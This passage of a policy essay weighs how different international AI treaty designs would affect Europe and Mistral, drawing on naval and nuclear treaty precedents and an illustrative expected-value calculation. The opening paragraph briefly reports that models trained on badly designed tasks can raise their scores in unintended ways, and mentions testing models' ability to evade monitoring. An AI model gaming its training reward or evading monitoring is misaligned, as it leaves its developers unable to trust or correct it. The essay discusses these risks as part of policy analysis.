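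Kaplan also thinks developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That worries him because a model trained on badly designed tasks can learn to raise its score in ways its developers did not intend. He would rather combine several checks, including tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring. He would also put outside auditors in companies, and require a delay before a company uses a new model internally to help build the next one.

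Kaplan's objection shows that perplexity shouldn't be the only measure, but OpenAI doesn't propose using it alone. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning and that laboratories' scores are hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might prefer a measure on which it does well, but anyone can check Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 against what the two models could do.

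A ceiling set above today's best models would leave Mistral plenty of room. It could more than double Large 4's score of 26 on the Intelligence Index before reaching Claude Opus 5.5's 58. The successor would probably be legal as well. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that ten times the compute lowers log-perplexity by about 11% if methods stay the same. Mistral has published no figure for Large 4, but if it matched GPT-4's 0.91, the successor would reach about 0.81. Lower is better, and that is still well above the 0.76 OpenAI has already reached, and further still from the range around 0.69 that worries Pachocki. The 2020 result may well not hold for OpenAI's code, and better methods would lower the number further, but the gap leaves a lot of room for error.

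Mistral did not join the American companies' calls to slow down and sees them as a tactic to protect their lead, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). A ceiling would shrink that lead, at least at first. If the leaders stopped at the ceiling, Mistral, now seven to nine months behind, could catch up in that time at the leaders' past pace, or in 14 to 18 months at half that pace. A ceiling based on perplexity would suit Mistral particularly well, because much of its work goes into reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not capture.

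Mistral would run into trouble later, when it reached the ceiling. A developer could go further only by showing that it can monitor its models, and the leaders have more people and computing power for that research. They might get past the ceiling while Mistral was still working on its evidence. Mistral also publishes its weights, and it can't monitor copies on other people's machines. If negotiators applied the monitoring rule to every copy, Mistral could build a model beyond the ceiling and rent out access to it, but could not publish its weights. A ceiling low enough to cover the models of 2026 would create these problems much sooner.

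### A freeze at present strength

The best-known national freeze was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers limited the total tonnage of their largest warships. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a third of the American and British figure.

France had asked for twice as much. In December 1921 its delegates wanted to build ten ships of 35,000 tons each, or 350,000 tons in all. French shipyards and arsenals had spent the First World War supplying the army while other countries expanded their navies, so a quota based on the fleets of 1921 would make a temporary weakness permanent. France also had an overseas empire and coasts on two seas to defend, and it resented being given the same quota as Italy.

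The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, bypassed the French delegates and appealed directly to their prime minister, Aristide Briand. Briand accepted a limit of 175,000 tons for battleships, the ships France could least afford. He refused similar cuts in cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which he regarded as defensive. France then asked for 90,000 tons of submarines, while Britain wanted to abolish them. The conference capped the size and guns of each cruiser but did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers or submarines, so France could still build as many of both as it wanted.

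France might not have built many more battleships without the quota. The treaty allowed it to start new ones in 1927, four years before the United States and Japan could, but it started none until 1932 and spent its money on smaller warships instead. The treaty also let any member leave from the end of 1936, with two years' notice, so France had not accepted its rank permanently. The leaders made sacrifices too. Scher and colleagues point out that the American and other navies had to scrap dozens of large ships.

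A freeze on AI would not affect Large 4, but whether Mistral could train a successor would depend on what the treaty limited. If it held every developer to its largest training run so far, Mistral could repeat Large 4 but not build anything ten times larger. If it froze the number of chips in each country, Mistral could legally train the successor, but this would take 10 to 20 months on the cluster that trained Large 4, or three to six months on the 13,800 chips near Paris. A few weeks' difference in the start date of such a freeze could decide whether Mistral had a few thousand chips or more than 17,000 for the next decade.

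Quotas could also fix shares of the world total. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing power and could add more as the total grew. Mistral could then train the successor, but Europe would have to abandon any plan to triple its share. The ratio France got in 1922, and complained about, would be much better for Europe, which would be lucky to get it today. That ratio was about a third of the American total, which would be more than 5% of the world's computing power because the United States certainly has more than 15%.

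Separate national quotas would cause further problems, because Mistral's Swedish site would count against Sweden's quota and chips that Microsoft rented near Paris would count against France's. A joint European quota would avoid some of these problems, but 27 governments would then have to decide whose chips to leave out.

The naval comparison fails in an important way, because battleships had no civilian use. A fleet's value depended on how it compared with the enemy's, so France could accept fewer ships if possible enemies also had fewer. Banks, hospitals and software companies also use AI chips, and their needs don't shrink when another country agrees to a limit. A freeze on chips would limit the use of AI along with the training of new models, unless inspectors could tell the two apart.

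Tonnage was also a fairly stable measure of strength, whereas developers get more capability from the same number of chips every year. Under a strict freeze on chips, the country with the best methods would pull ahead. Mistral thinks its own methods are the best, but the evidence so far suggests that Anthropic's or OpenAI's are.

### A treaty with two classes of states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep their weapons, and required all other members to promise never to acquire any. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met the cutoff, but West Germany and Italy did not.

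West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but many of its politicians were still furious when the superpowers' draft became known in early 1967. The former chancellor Konrad Adenauer called it a worse version of the Morgenthau Plan, an American wartime proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry.

Much of the anger was about reactors. International inspectors would examine civilian plants in West Germany and Italy, and might pass on industrial secrets. They would not examine plants in the nuclear-weapon states, which competed with both countries to sell reactors. West Germany and Italy also depended on the United States for enriched uranium, and feared that it could use the treaty as a reason to withhold fuel. Companies that worked on weapons might also learn things that helped them build better power stations, and inspections could not remove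 that advantage.

West Germany and Italy won several assurances before they signed in 1969:

- Every member has the right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the treaty promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge.
- Inspections must not hamper economic or technological development. They were to follow nuclear material through certain strategic points, an approach that West German researchers had helped to develop, and not open every door in a plant.
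- The European Community's nuclear agency, Euratom, could negotiate inspections jointly for its members.
- In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to admit the same inspectors to their own civilian plants.
- The treaty would run for 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. Italy had pressed for a time limit.

The treaty did not bind them until they ratified it, and delaying ratification after they signed gave them leverage for six years. Both ratified in May 1975, two years after Euratom had agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency on how inspections would work.

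Their civilian industries did well enough. In 1970 West Germany joined Britain and the Netherlands in a company to enrich uranium, which made all three less dependent on American fuel. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell reactors and enrichment technology to Brazil. The fears of 1967 proved exaggerated, perhaps partly because governments took them seriously and got the terms changed.

An AI treaty of this type might name the developers allowed to train above some threshold, or admit whoever had already crossed it by a certain date. Mistral could keep using and selling Large 4. Without a licence it could not train the successor, while OpenAI and Anthropic could train models that size or larger.

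Mistral would probably qualify if the treaty admitted everyone who had trained a model with 10^25 FLOP before 2027. It would not qualify if the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic would qualify only through whichever of its models exceeded that figure. Negotiators would presumably decide whom they wanted to admit and then choose the criterion.

Scher and colleagues' draft also has two classes of country, although its training limits apply to everyone. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the council that governs the treaty, and each could veto its decisions. The council could admit other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development, which might include the Netherlands because of ASML. Until it admitted France, a Chinese official could stop a training run in Paris without French officials having the same right in Beijing.

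Equal limits would also preserve Anthropic's lead over Mistral for as long as the treaty lasted, because everyone could keep their existing models. Anthropic would still have Claude Fable 5.2, and Mistral would still have Large 4.

The nuclear comparison does not hold for civilian use. A power station runs on uranium enriched to a few per cent, while a bomb usually needs around 90%, so a country can give up bombs and keep its power stations. AI has no such dividing line. The ability that lets Large 4 find and repair flaws in a bank's software also helps an attacker find them, and a more capable general model is better at both. Mistral would therefore be giving up its next product, unlike West Germany, which gave up bombs it had no right to sell.

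The nuclear powers also did not earn money by selling explosions, whereas licensed AI developers would sell the forbidden technology to customers in unlicensed states. Those states would need a promise of access in return. The 1968 treaty contains a similar promise. Engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, and the nuclear-weapon states promised to supply the service without discrimination and as cheaply as possible, without charging for research. No country ever received the service, because the idea turned out to be impractical. Beyond a general promise of access to foreign models, Europe would need to know who could suspend the service, on what grounds and for how long.

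### The designs compared

The table assumes that each treaty starts now, leaves existing models in use and counts reinforcement learning as training. "Successor" means a model trained with 1 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Large 4 | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap of 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | Mistral may use and sell it, but may add only 10^23 FLOP of training | forbidden |
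| Compute cap of 10^27 FLOP (Miotti; Aguirre) | allowed, subject to licensing or monitoring | allowed, subject to licensing or monitoring; Miotti's speed limit might rule out the Paris site |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP (existing law, no cap) | allowed, probably with extra duties | allowed, with extra duties |
| Capability ceiling above today's best models | allowed | allowed unless it exceeds the ceiling, which is unlikely |
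| National freeze on the largest training run | allowed, and Mistral may repeat the run | forbidden |
| National freeze on the number of chips | allowed | allowed, but takes 10 to 20 months without the Paris site |
| National freeze on shares of world computing power | allowed | allowed |
| Two-class treaty, Mistral unlicensed | Mistral may use and sell it | forbidden if it exceeds the threshold |
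| Two-class treaty, Mistral licensed | allowed | allowed |

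## Does Europe have anything to forgo?

Europe would give up very little under a treaty that capped everyone's models somewhere above today's best, but a good deal under one that stopped training at the level Mistral has already reached.

To forgo something is to give up what one would otherwise have had, so the cost of a treaty to Europe is

cost = value of Europe's likely future without the treaty − value of its likely future with it.

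Comparing the treaty with the present, rather than with a future without a treaty, can mislead in both directions. Suppose Mistral is nine months behind now and would be two years behind by 2030 without a treaty. A treaty that held the gap at nine months would be a gain for Europe, even though it would look like a freeze. If Mistral would have caught up by 2030, Europe would give up a lot under the same treaty, even though Mistral kept everything it has today. Europe could also gain overall from a treaty because a future without one may include more cut-offs like the one in June, along with whatever harm uncontrolled AI does.

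### Four kinds of loss

Europe could lose four different things:

1. a capability it already has, such as Large 4
2. the chance of reaching the frontier
3. its relative rank, meaning its place behind the United States and China and its distance from them
4. an industry built on near-frontier models, which includes Mistral's sales, its research team and the companies that build products on its models.

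Of these, Europe is least likely to lose the capability it already has. All the main treaty designs would leave existing models in use, and nobody could recall the published weights.

A treaty can take away one of the other three and leave the rest. If states agreed to build nothing stronger than today's best models, Mistral could keep improving its products for a year or more and would move closer to the leaders. Europe would lose only the chance to surpass today's best models. Under the cap of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, the distance between Mistral and the American companies might hardly change, because they would have to stop too. But Mistral could never train another model the size of Large 4, and its business would shrink to selling, adapting and running what already exists.

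People often disagree about what Europe would lose under a treaty because they have different losses in mind. Those who say Europe has nothing to lose are usually thinking of the frontier, while those who fear a treaty usually worry about rank. The industry gets less attention, although it is the only one of the three that already has paying customers.

### "Europe would give up nothing"

The argument that restraint is free for Europe goes like this:

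1. Europe is not at the frontier.
2. Europe will not get there.
3. Nobody forgoes what they would never have had.
4. So restraint costs Europe nothing.

Europe is not at the frontier by any strict definition, since Mistral is seven to nine months behind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term "AI middle-power" for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer and "so cannot regulate at the point of model creation". That description fits most of the world well but Europe badly, because France can regulate Mistral while it is training a model, and a treaty with a low limit would require France to do so. Europe can therefore be behind the frontier and still have AI development that other states want it to restrain.

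The claim that Europe will not reach the frontier is probably right for the next few years, but it is a forecast. Semafor puts American AI computing power at 25 gigawatts. Mistral's goal of 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 is less than 1% of that. The gigawatt it hopes for by 2030 is 4%, and the Americans will have built much more by then. To catch up, Mistral would need a big improvement in methods, governments willing to give it most of Europe's public computing power, or a long interruption at the leading companies, which could happen if, for example, a serious accident led Washington to halt its own developers. All of these are unlikely but conceivable.

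Mistral's valuation gives a very rough idea of its odds of catching up. Investors valued it at about $24 billion in September, while OpenAI is worth $852 billion. If they were paying only for the chance that Mistral becomes as valuable as OpenAI, the price would imply a chance of 24 / 852, or about 3%. Investors would want better odds than that, because they have to wait for years and later funding rounds will shrink their stakes. Mistral could also reach the frontier without becoming as valuable as OpenAI, which makes its chance of catching up higher still. But investors are also paying for the business Mistral already has, which lowers the estimate. The true figure could well be 1% or 10%, but it is hard to read the price as a bet that Mistral will probably catch up.

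The third step in the argument fails if Mistral has any chance of reaching the frontier, because even a small chance of a large gain is worth something. A 3% chance of something worth €400 billion has an expected value of €12 billion, which is more than Mistral has ever raised from investors.

Even if Mistral had no chance of overtaking the leading developers, Europe could still have something to forgo, because a treaty might also limit models well behind the frontier. Mistral hopes to reach a revenue run rate of $1 billion this year by selling such models, and Europe would lose sales and jobs under a cap low enough to stop its next one. The argument that Europe has nothing to forgo works reasonably well for a capability ceiling above today's best models, but not for the treaty that Scher and colleagues have drafted.

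### "A treaty would lock Europe into second place"

The opposite argument also has a plausible start:

1. Europe is behind.
2. A treaty preserves the present order of states.
3. Without a treaty, Europe would rise.
4. Rank matters.
5. So a treaty harms Europe.

"Second place" is flattering, since Mistral trails at least four Chinese developers as well as the American ones. Third place would be more accurate.

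Whether a treaty preserves the ranking of states in AI depends on its terms. A national freeze or a two-class treaty is designed to preserve it. An equal compute cap preserves it in part, because the leaders keep their stronger models. A common ceiling lets states that are behind catch up, because it holds back only those that have reached it.

When Mensch presented Large 4 in October, he said that "the narrative that Europe cannot compete is something that is not true", according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*. Large 4 narrowed the gap to the frontier, and Mistral will soon have about as many chips as some Chinese labs. Its models will almost certainly be much better in two years than they are now.

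Rising in rank is harder because the leaders are improving too, and AI seems to be speeding up their research. Without a treaty, Europe might well fall further behind. A ceiling that held the leaders back may be Mistral's most realistic way to catch up, so Europeans who worry mainly about rank should perhaps ask for one.

The two arguments also contradict each other, because the first assumes that Europe has no chance of reaching the frontier and the second assumes that it is getting closer. Europe most likely has a small chance, so it would give up more in a treaty than the first argument implies and much less than the second implies.

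A model's rank matters for profits, because customers who need the best model will pay extra for it, and in negotiations, because the owner of the best model can threaten to withhold it. Mensch wrote in his Le Monde column that Europe risked an "economic regime of dependence without equivalent in the history of civilization", as ITPro quotes him. Rank also matters for cyber defence. But a hospital that uses AI to plan its operations benefits just as much from its model if a hospital in Texas has a better one.

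Europe's rank in AI hardly affects its exposure to the danger that motivates a treaty. If a company in California lost control of an AI system that could kill everyone, Europeans would be as exposed as Californians. Europe 2031, a scenario the Semafor columnist worked on with policy thinkers and investors, describes a Europe that becomes an economic backwater because it does not change course. The other writers thought this would be a disaster, but they also thought far worse outcomes were possible, including human extinction. Anyone who takes both dangers seriously has to count both as risks of a future without a treaty.

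### Are Mistral's models worth restraining?

If Mistral's models were harmless, other states would have no good reason to ask Europe to limit them. A model's danger depends on its absolute capability and on who can get hold of it, so we can't judge from Mistral's rank whether its models are harmless.

Large 4 is roughly as capable overall as the American models of spring 2026, whose developers published assessments of the dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) collects these assessments. In the table, "before safeguards" means without the measures the developer added to stop misuse.

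| Model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | "High", below "Critical" | "High", below "Critical" |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | needs at least the company's ASL-3 protections | roughly as capable as Opus 4.6 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | "high risk" before safeguards, moderate or lower with them | moderate |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | below the company's alert threshold | reaches the alert threshold, but not the critical level |
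| Large 3 (Mistral) | no tests mentioned | no tests mentioned |

Three of the four American developers thought their models could help enough with biological or chemical weapons to need special protection. Large 4 is at a similar general level, so it would be a little surprising if it had none of the same abilities. However, a general score is weak evidence of ability in biology, and science is Large 4's weakest category on the Intelligence Index. Nobody seems to have published a test that would settle whether Large 4 has these abilities.

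The evidence on cyberattacks is better. Mistral reports that Large 4 solves 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a subset of 35. Anthropic thinks tests of this kind have become too easy to separate the best models, so the comparison shows only that Large 4 has the skills they test. The released version scores 51 on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, one point more than the preview. Mistral also quotes the American consultancy Booz Allen, whose own tests found that Large 4 detected about as many software flaws as frontier models. A partner's praise in a product announcement is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the independent scores.

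Mistral also publishes its weights, so its lag is in effect the time defenders have after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model and before it appears in a free Mistral model. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in nearly every major operating system and browser, and some runs cost less than $50. Anthropic released its successor, Fable 5, in June. If Mistral stays seven to nine months behind, it will match Fable 5 between January and March 2027. Chinese developers would probably publish such a model first, so Mistral's would add less danger, though the model itself would be no safer.

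Mistral has put some work into refusals. In the company's own tests, Large 4 refused 97% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

An outside test of older models was much less favorable. In 2025, the AI security company Enkrypt AI examined two of Mistral's Pixtral models, which handle images as well as text, and found them 18 to 40 times more likely than rival models to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Euronews reported. Enkrypt AI sells protection against such answers. A ratio of 40 also means that the rival gave them at most 2.5% of the time, so the gap is due as much to how reliably the rival refused as to how often Mistral's models failed to. And a model that answers a forbidden question may not be able to give useful help. The result is good evidence that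 Mistral did little about refusals in 2025, but it shows little about how dangerous its models were or are.

### An F for safety

Outsiders know little about how Mistral decides whether a model is safe enough to release. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Mistral came last, with 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4. It failed five areas and got a D- for sharing information. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. The reviewers also found Mistral the most dismissive of the nine about frontier AI's risks.

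Mistral received failing grades in five areas mostly because it had published so little for the reviewers to assess. An F for that reason doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but it leaves outsiders to guess whether it is. Two other things may have lowered the grade, though they can't explain failures in five areas. The institute wants stricter limits on advanced AI, and two of its indicators measure whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. The reviewers also considered evidence only up to 3 June, so they judged Mistral on Large 3 and not on Large 4, which security companies and state authorities tested before its release.

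The most important missing document is a safety framework, in which a developer states in advance what abilities would make it add safeguards or stop. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed it among six signatories that had not yet published a framework, while 12 other companies had. The 12 include the start-ups Magic and Cohere, so a shortage of staff is a weak excuse. The safety index's reviewers found that Mistral still had not published one in June. According to news.at, Mistral's documents on Large 4 also do not specify whether the model counts as a systemic risk under the AI Act.

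Mistral might answer that open models are good for safety because more people can examine and use them. CNA quoted Pierre Stock as saying he was "not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist". Someone who shares that view could still want to know, before an irreversible release, what a person with bad intentions could do with the model.

Stopping only Mistral would achieve little, but a rule that binds everyone should include it, since its large models will eventually reach whatever level the rule is meant to prevent. Some treaties could also put Mistral at a serious disadvantage by requiring developers that want a licence, or want to exceed a capability ceiling, to show safety evidence that Mistral has not yet published. Publishing a safety framework and the results of dangerous-capability tests would cost far less than a new cluster of chips.

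### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose Europe has to choose between continuing to build its own models and signing a treaty that guarantees it access to the best foreign ones. The choice depends on how likely Europe is to catch up, how much it would gain if it did, and how much losing access would hurt it. Nobody knows these numbers. Those below are invented and only show how the three factors combine.

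Let p be the chance that Europe reaches the frontier without a treaty. Success would be worth €400 billion to Europe over the next decade or so. If Europe fails, it has a 25% chance of a long cut-off from the best foreign models, which would cost it €200 billion. Uninterrupted use of foreign models counts as zero. In billions of euros, the future without a treaty is then worth

p × 400 − (1 − p) × 0.25 × 200 = 450p − 50.

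With the treaty, Europe gives up its chance of success but avoids the cut-off, so this future is worth zero. The treaty is better if 450p − 50 is less than zero, so p, the chance of catching up, must be below 50 / 450, or about 11%. Europe would gain €36.5 billion by signing if p were 3%, and lose €40 billion if it were 20%.

This assumes a perfect guarantee and a treaty that leaves Mistral's present business alone. Suppose instead that the guarantee has a 10% chance of failing and that failure would again cost €200 billion, which gives an expected cost of €20 billion. Suppose also that a stricter treaty would end Europe's near-frontier industry, worth another €20 billion, close to investors' valuation of Mistral.

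| Treaty | Value to Europe (€ billion) | Better than no treaty if the chance of catching up is below |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect guarantee, industry continues | 0 | 11% |
| Guarantee may fail, industry continues | −20 | 6.7% |
| Perfect guarantee, industry ends | −20 | 6.7% |
| Guarantee may fail, industry ends | −40 | 2.2% |

The last row still overstates the treaty's value. If Europe no longer had its own developer, a broken guarantee would do more damage, because Europe would have only old models to fall back on. If the damage rose from €200 billion to €300 billion, the treaty would be worth −20 − 0.1 × 300, or −€50 billion. The future without a treaty is worth the same amount if Europe has no chance of catching up, so Europe would do better to refuse if it has any chance.

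The 11% in the top row also depends on the other assumptions. It would fall to about 6% if success were worth €800 billion, and rise to 20% if the chance of a cut-off were 50% instead of 25%. Someone who thinks Europe has a 5% chance of success can therefore reasonably favour or oppose a treaty, depending on how much they trust Washington and what they think leadership is worth.

The calculation so far also leaves out the treaty's purpose, which is to make a catastrophe less likely. If Europe's signature reduced the chance of a catastrophe that would cost Europe €100 trillion by a tenth of a percentage point, that would be worth another €100 billion. The treaty in the top row would then be the better choice if Europe's chance of catching up were below 33%. Only the effect of Europe's own signature counts, because an agreement between the United States and China would protect Europe to some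 extent even if it stayed out. That effect may still be large if other states would refuse to stop while Europe kept building.

### What Europe could ask for

Europe could ask for guaranteed access to the best models, a share of computing power and a role in inspections. Researchers who study AI benefit-sharing, which means giving other countries part of what advanced AI produces, see such promises partly as a way to get states to join a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could attract states that are not at the forefront. It also cites work by Dennis and others, who think sharing may appeal to the leading states too, since it could increase their share of the world market. That is plausible for access to American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic already want European customers. But a promise to sell is easy to make while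 everyone wants to trade, and Europe needs one that would hold even if the American government wanted to stop the sales.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways a proposed American-led partnership of allied states and companies could give partner countries access to its trained model. Users in all the countries could send their requests to one central service, or the partnership could give the model to a licensed organisation in each country, which could adapt it and offer it to local users.

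The difference is decisive for Europe because Washington could cut off access to a central service in the United States, and a treaty clause forbidding this would work only as far as the American government was willing to obey it. If a European organisation held the weights, an order like the one in June would not stop it from running the model. Washington could still withhold the next version, but the next version would matter less under a treaty that limited new models.

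The United States would have serious objections. A spy or a criminal could steal any additional copy of the weights, and Anthropic would hardly want to give its best model to Mistral. A European host might be easier to accept if it trained no competing models, worked under American security rules and had no right to pass on the weights. Even this would be a departure for companies that guard their weights closely, so Europe would probably have to offer a lot in return.

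If Europe can't get a copy, the treaty should at least set conditions for suspending access. It could also release Europe from its own limits if access stopped. That release would give Washington a reason to keep its promise, but only if Europe still had a team that could train large models. The right to keep training near-frontier models would therefore protect Europe's access as well as Mistral's business.

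A share of computing power would be useful even under a strict limit on training, since companies need chips to run the models they already have. The proposal for an allied partnership also includes a world-leading cluster that the partners would buy jointly. If that cluster were in the United States, Europe would again have only access. Chips in European data centres are harder to take away, but each new generation needs a new American export licence. A promise of chips would be most credible if they were delivered in stages and each of Europe's obligations began only after the corresponding chips had arrived. Inspectors would have to count these chips like any others, or the other members would suspect that Europe was using them for forbidden training.

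A role in inspections would let Europe check for itself whether others were cheating. The treaty that Scher and colleagues have drafted offers it little here. The draft supports independent efforts by the United States and China to verify compliance, and Scher and colleagues want few parties in charge so that the agreement can respond quickly. This is sensible, because giving 27 more governments a say could stall any decision. Europe could meet the objection by asking for a single joint seat and a fixed number of inspectors with the right to enter American and Chinese data centres. The treaty itself should include this right, so that neither big power could withdraw it alone. Europe would also have to train and pay inspectors good enough to notice a hidden training run. A joint safety laboratory in Europe could help with that. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites an argument by Wasil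 and others that such laboratories would draw technical talent to the institutions that oversee a treaty.

It is unclear whether Europe could get any of this. The *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposal distinguishes a moral case for sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries from agreements that work more like deals. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, countries let others use their genetic resources in return for part of the benefits. Europe is too rich to rely on the moral case, so it would have to bargain with the leverage that the European Commission's experts listed, such as its market and industry.

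Some people doubt that middle powers have much influence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* argues that their markets, regional influence and regulation give them leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. It also discusses Leicht's critique of how this field expects middle powers to bring about change. One good reason for doubt is that market size gives leverage over companies, but the decision in June was a government's to make. ASML's machines give Europe leverage over governments too, but using it would be slow and costly.

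Europe's signature is also worth something in itself, because a treaty without it would leave a capable developer unrestricted. It is worth more the closer Mistral is to the frontier. If Mistral fell two or three years behind, the United States and China could safely ignore it for longer and would have less reason to offer Europe a copy of a model or a seat on a council. European governments could therefore gain bargaining power by funding Mistral now, even if the company never catches up, provided they start negotiating before the gap grows much wider.
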